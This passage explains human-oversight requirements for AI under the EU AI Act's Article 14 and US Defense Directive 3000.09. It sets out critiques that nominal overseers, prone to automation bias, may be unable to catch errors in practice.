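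These duties do not apply yet. Amendments published in July moved the date for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An unofficial edition of *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the changes, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies.

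The AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version dates from January 2023, and OpenAI's published terms with the Pentagon still cited it in early 2026. The directive calls for realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot, so a commander could satisfy it by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets.

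Critics object that such rules make someone answerable for a mistake without ensuring that this person could have prevented it. In 2022, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Green also concluded that a nominal overseer can make a flawed system look acceptable while taking the blame for its failures. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions will matter if a system causes harm.

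The objection is strongest against the clause on awareness of automation bias. Vicente and Matute's participants were misled by their AI even when they knew it made mistakes. A developer can easily provide awareness in a paragraph of the manual, but this protects the developer more than the operator. The rule that two people must confirm a result separately has a better basis, provided that neither sees the other's answer first. Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, did no better than individuals.

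But Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could read these provisions as requiring organisations to show how many serious errors their overseers catch at their normal workload. The American directive requires realistic testing, which could support a similar requirement. Without such a requirement, a Patriot crew that approved a launch within seconds, relying on a wrong label, might well have met the rule on human judgement.
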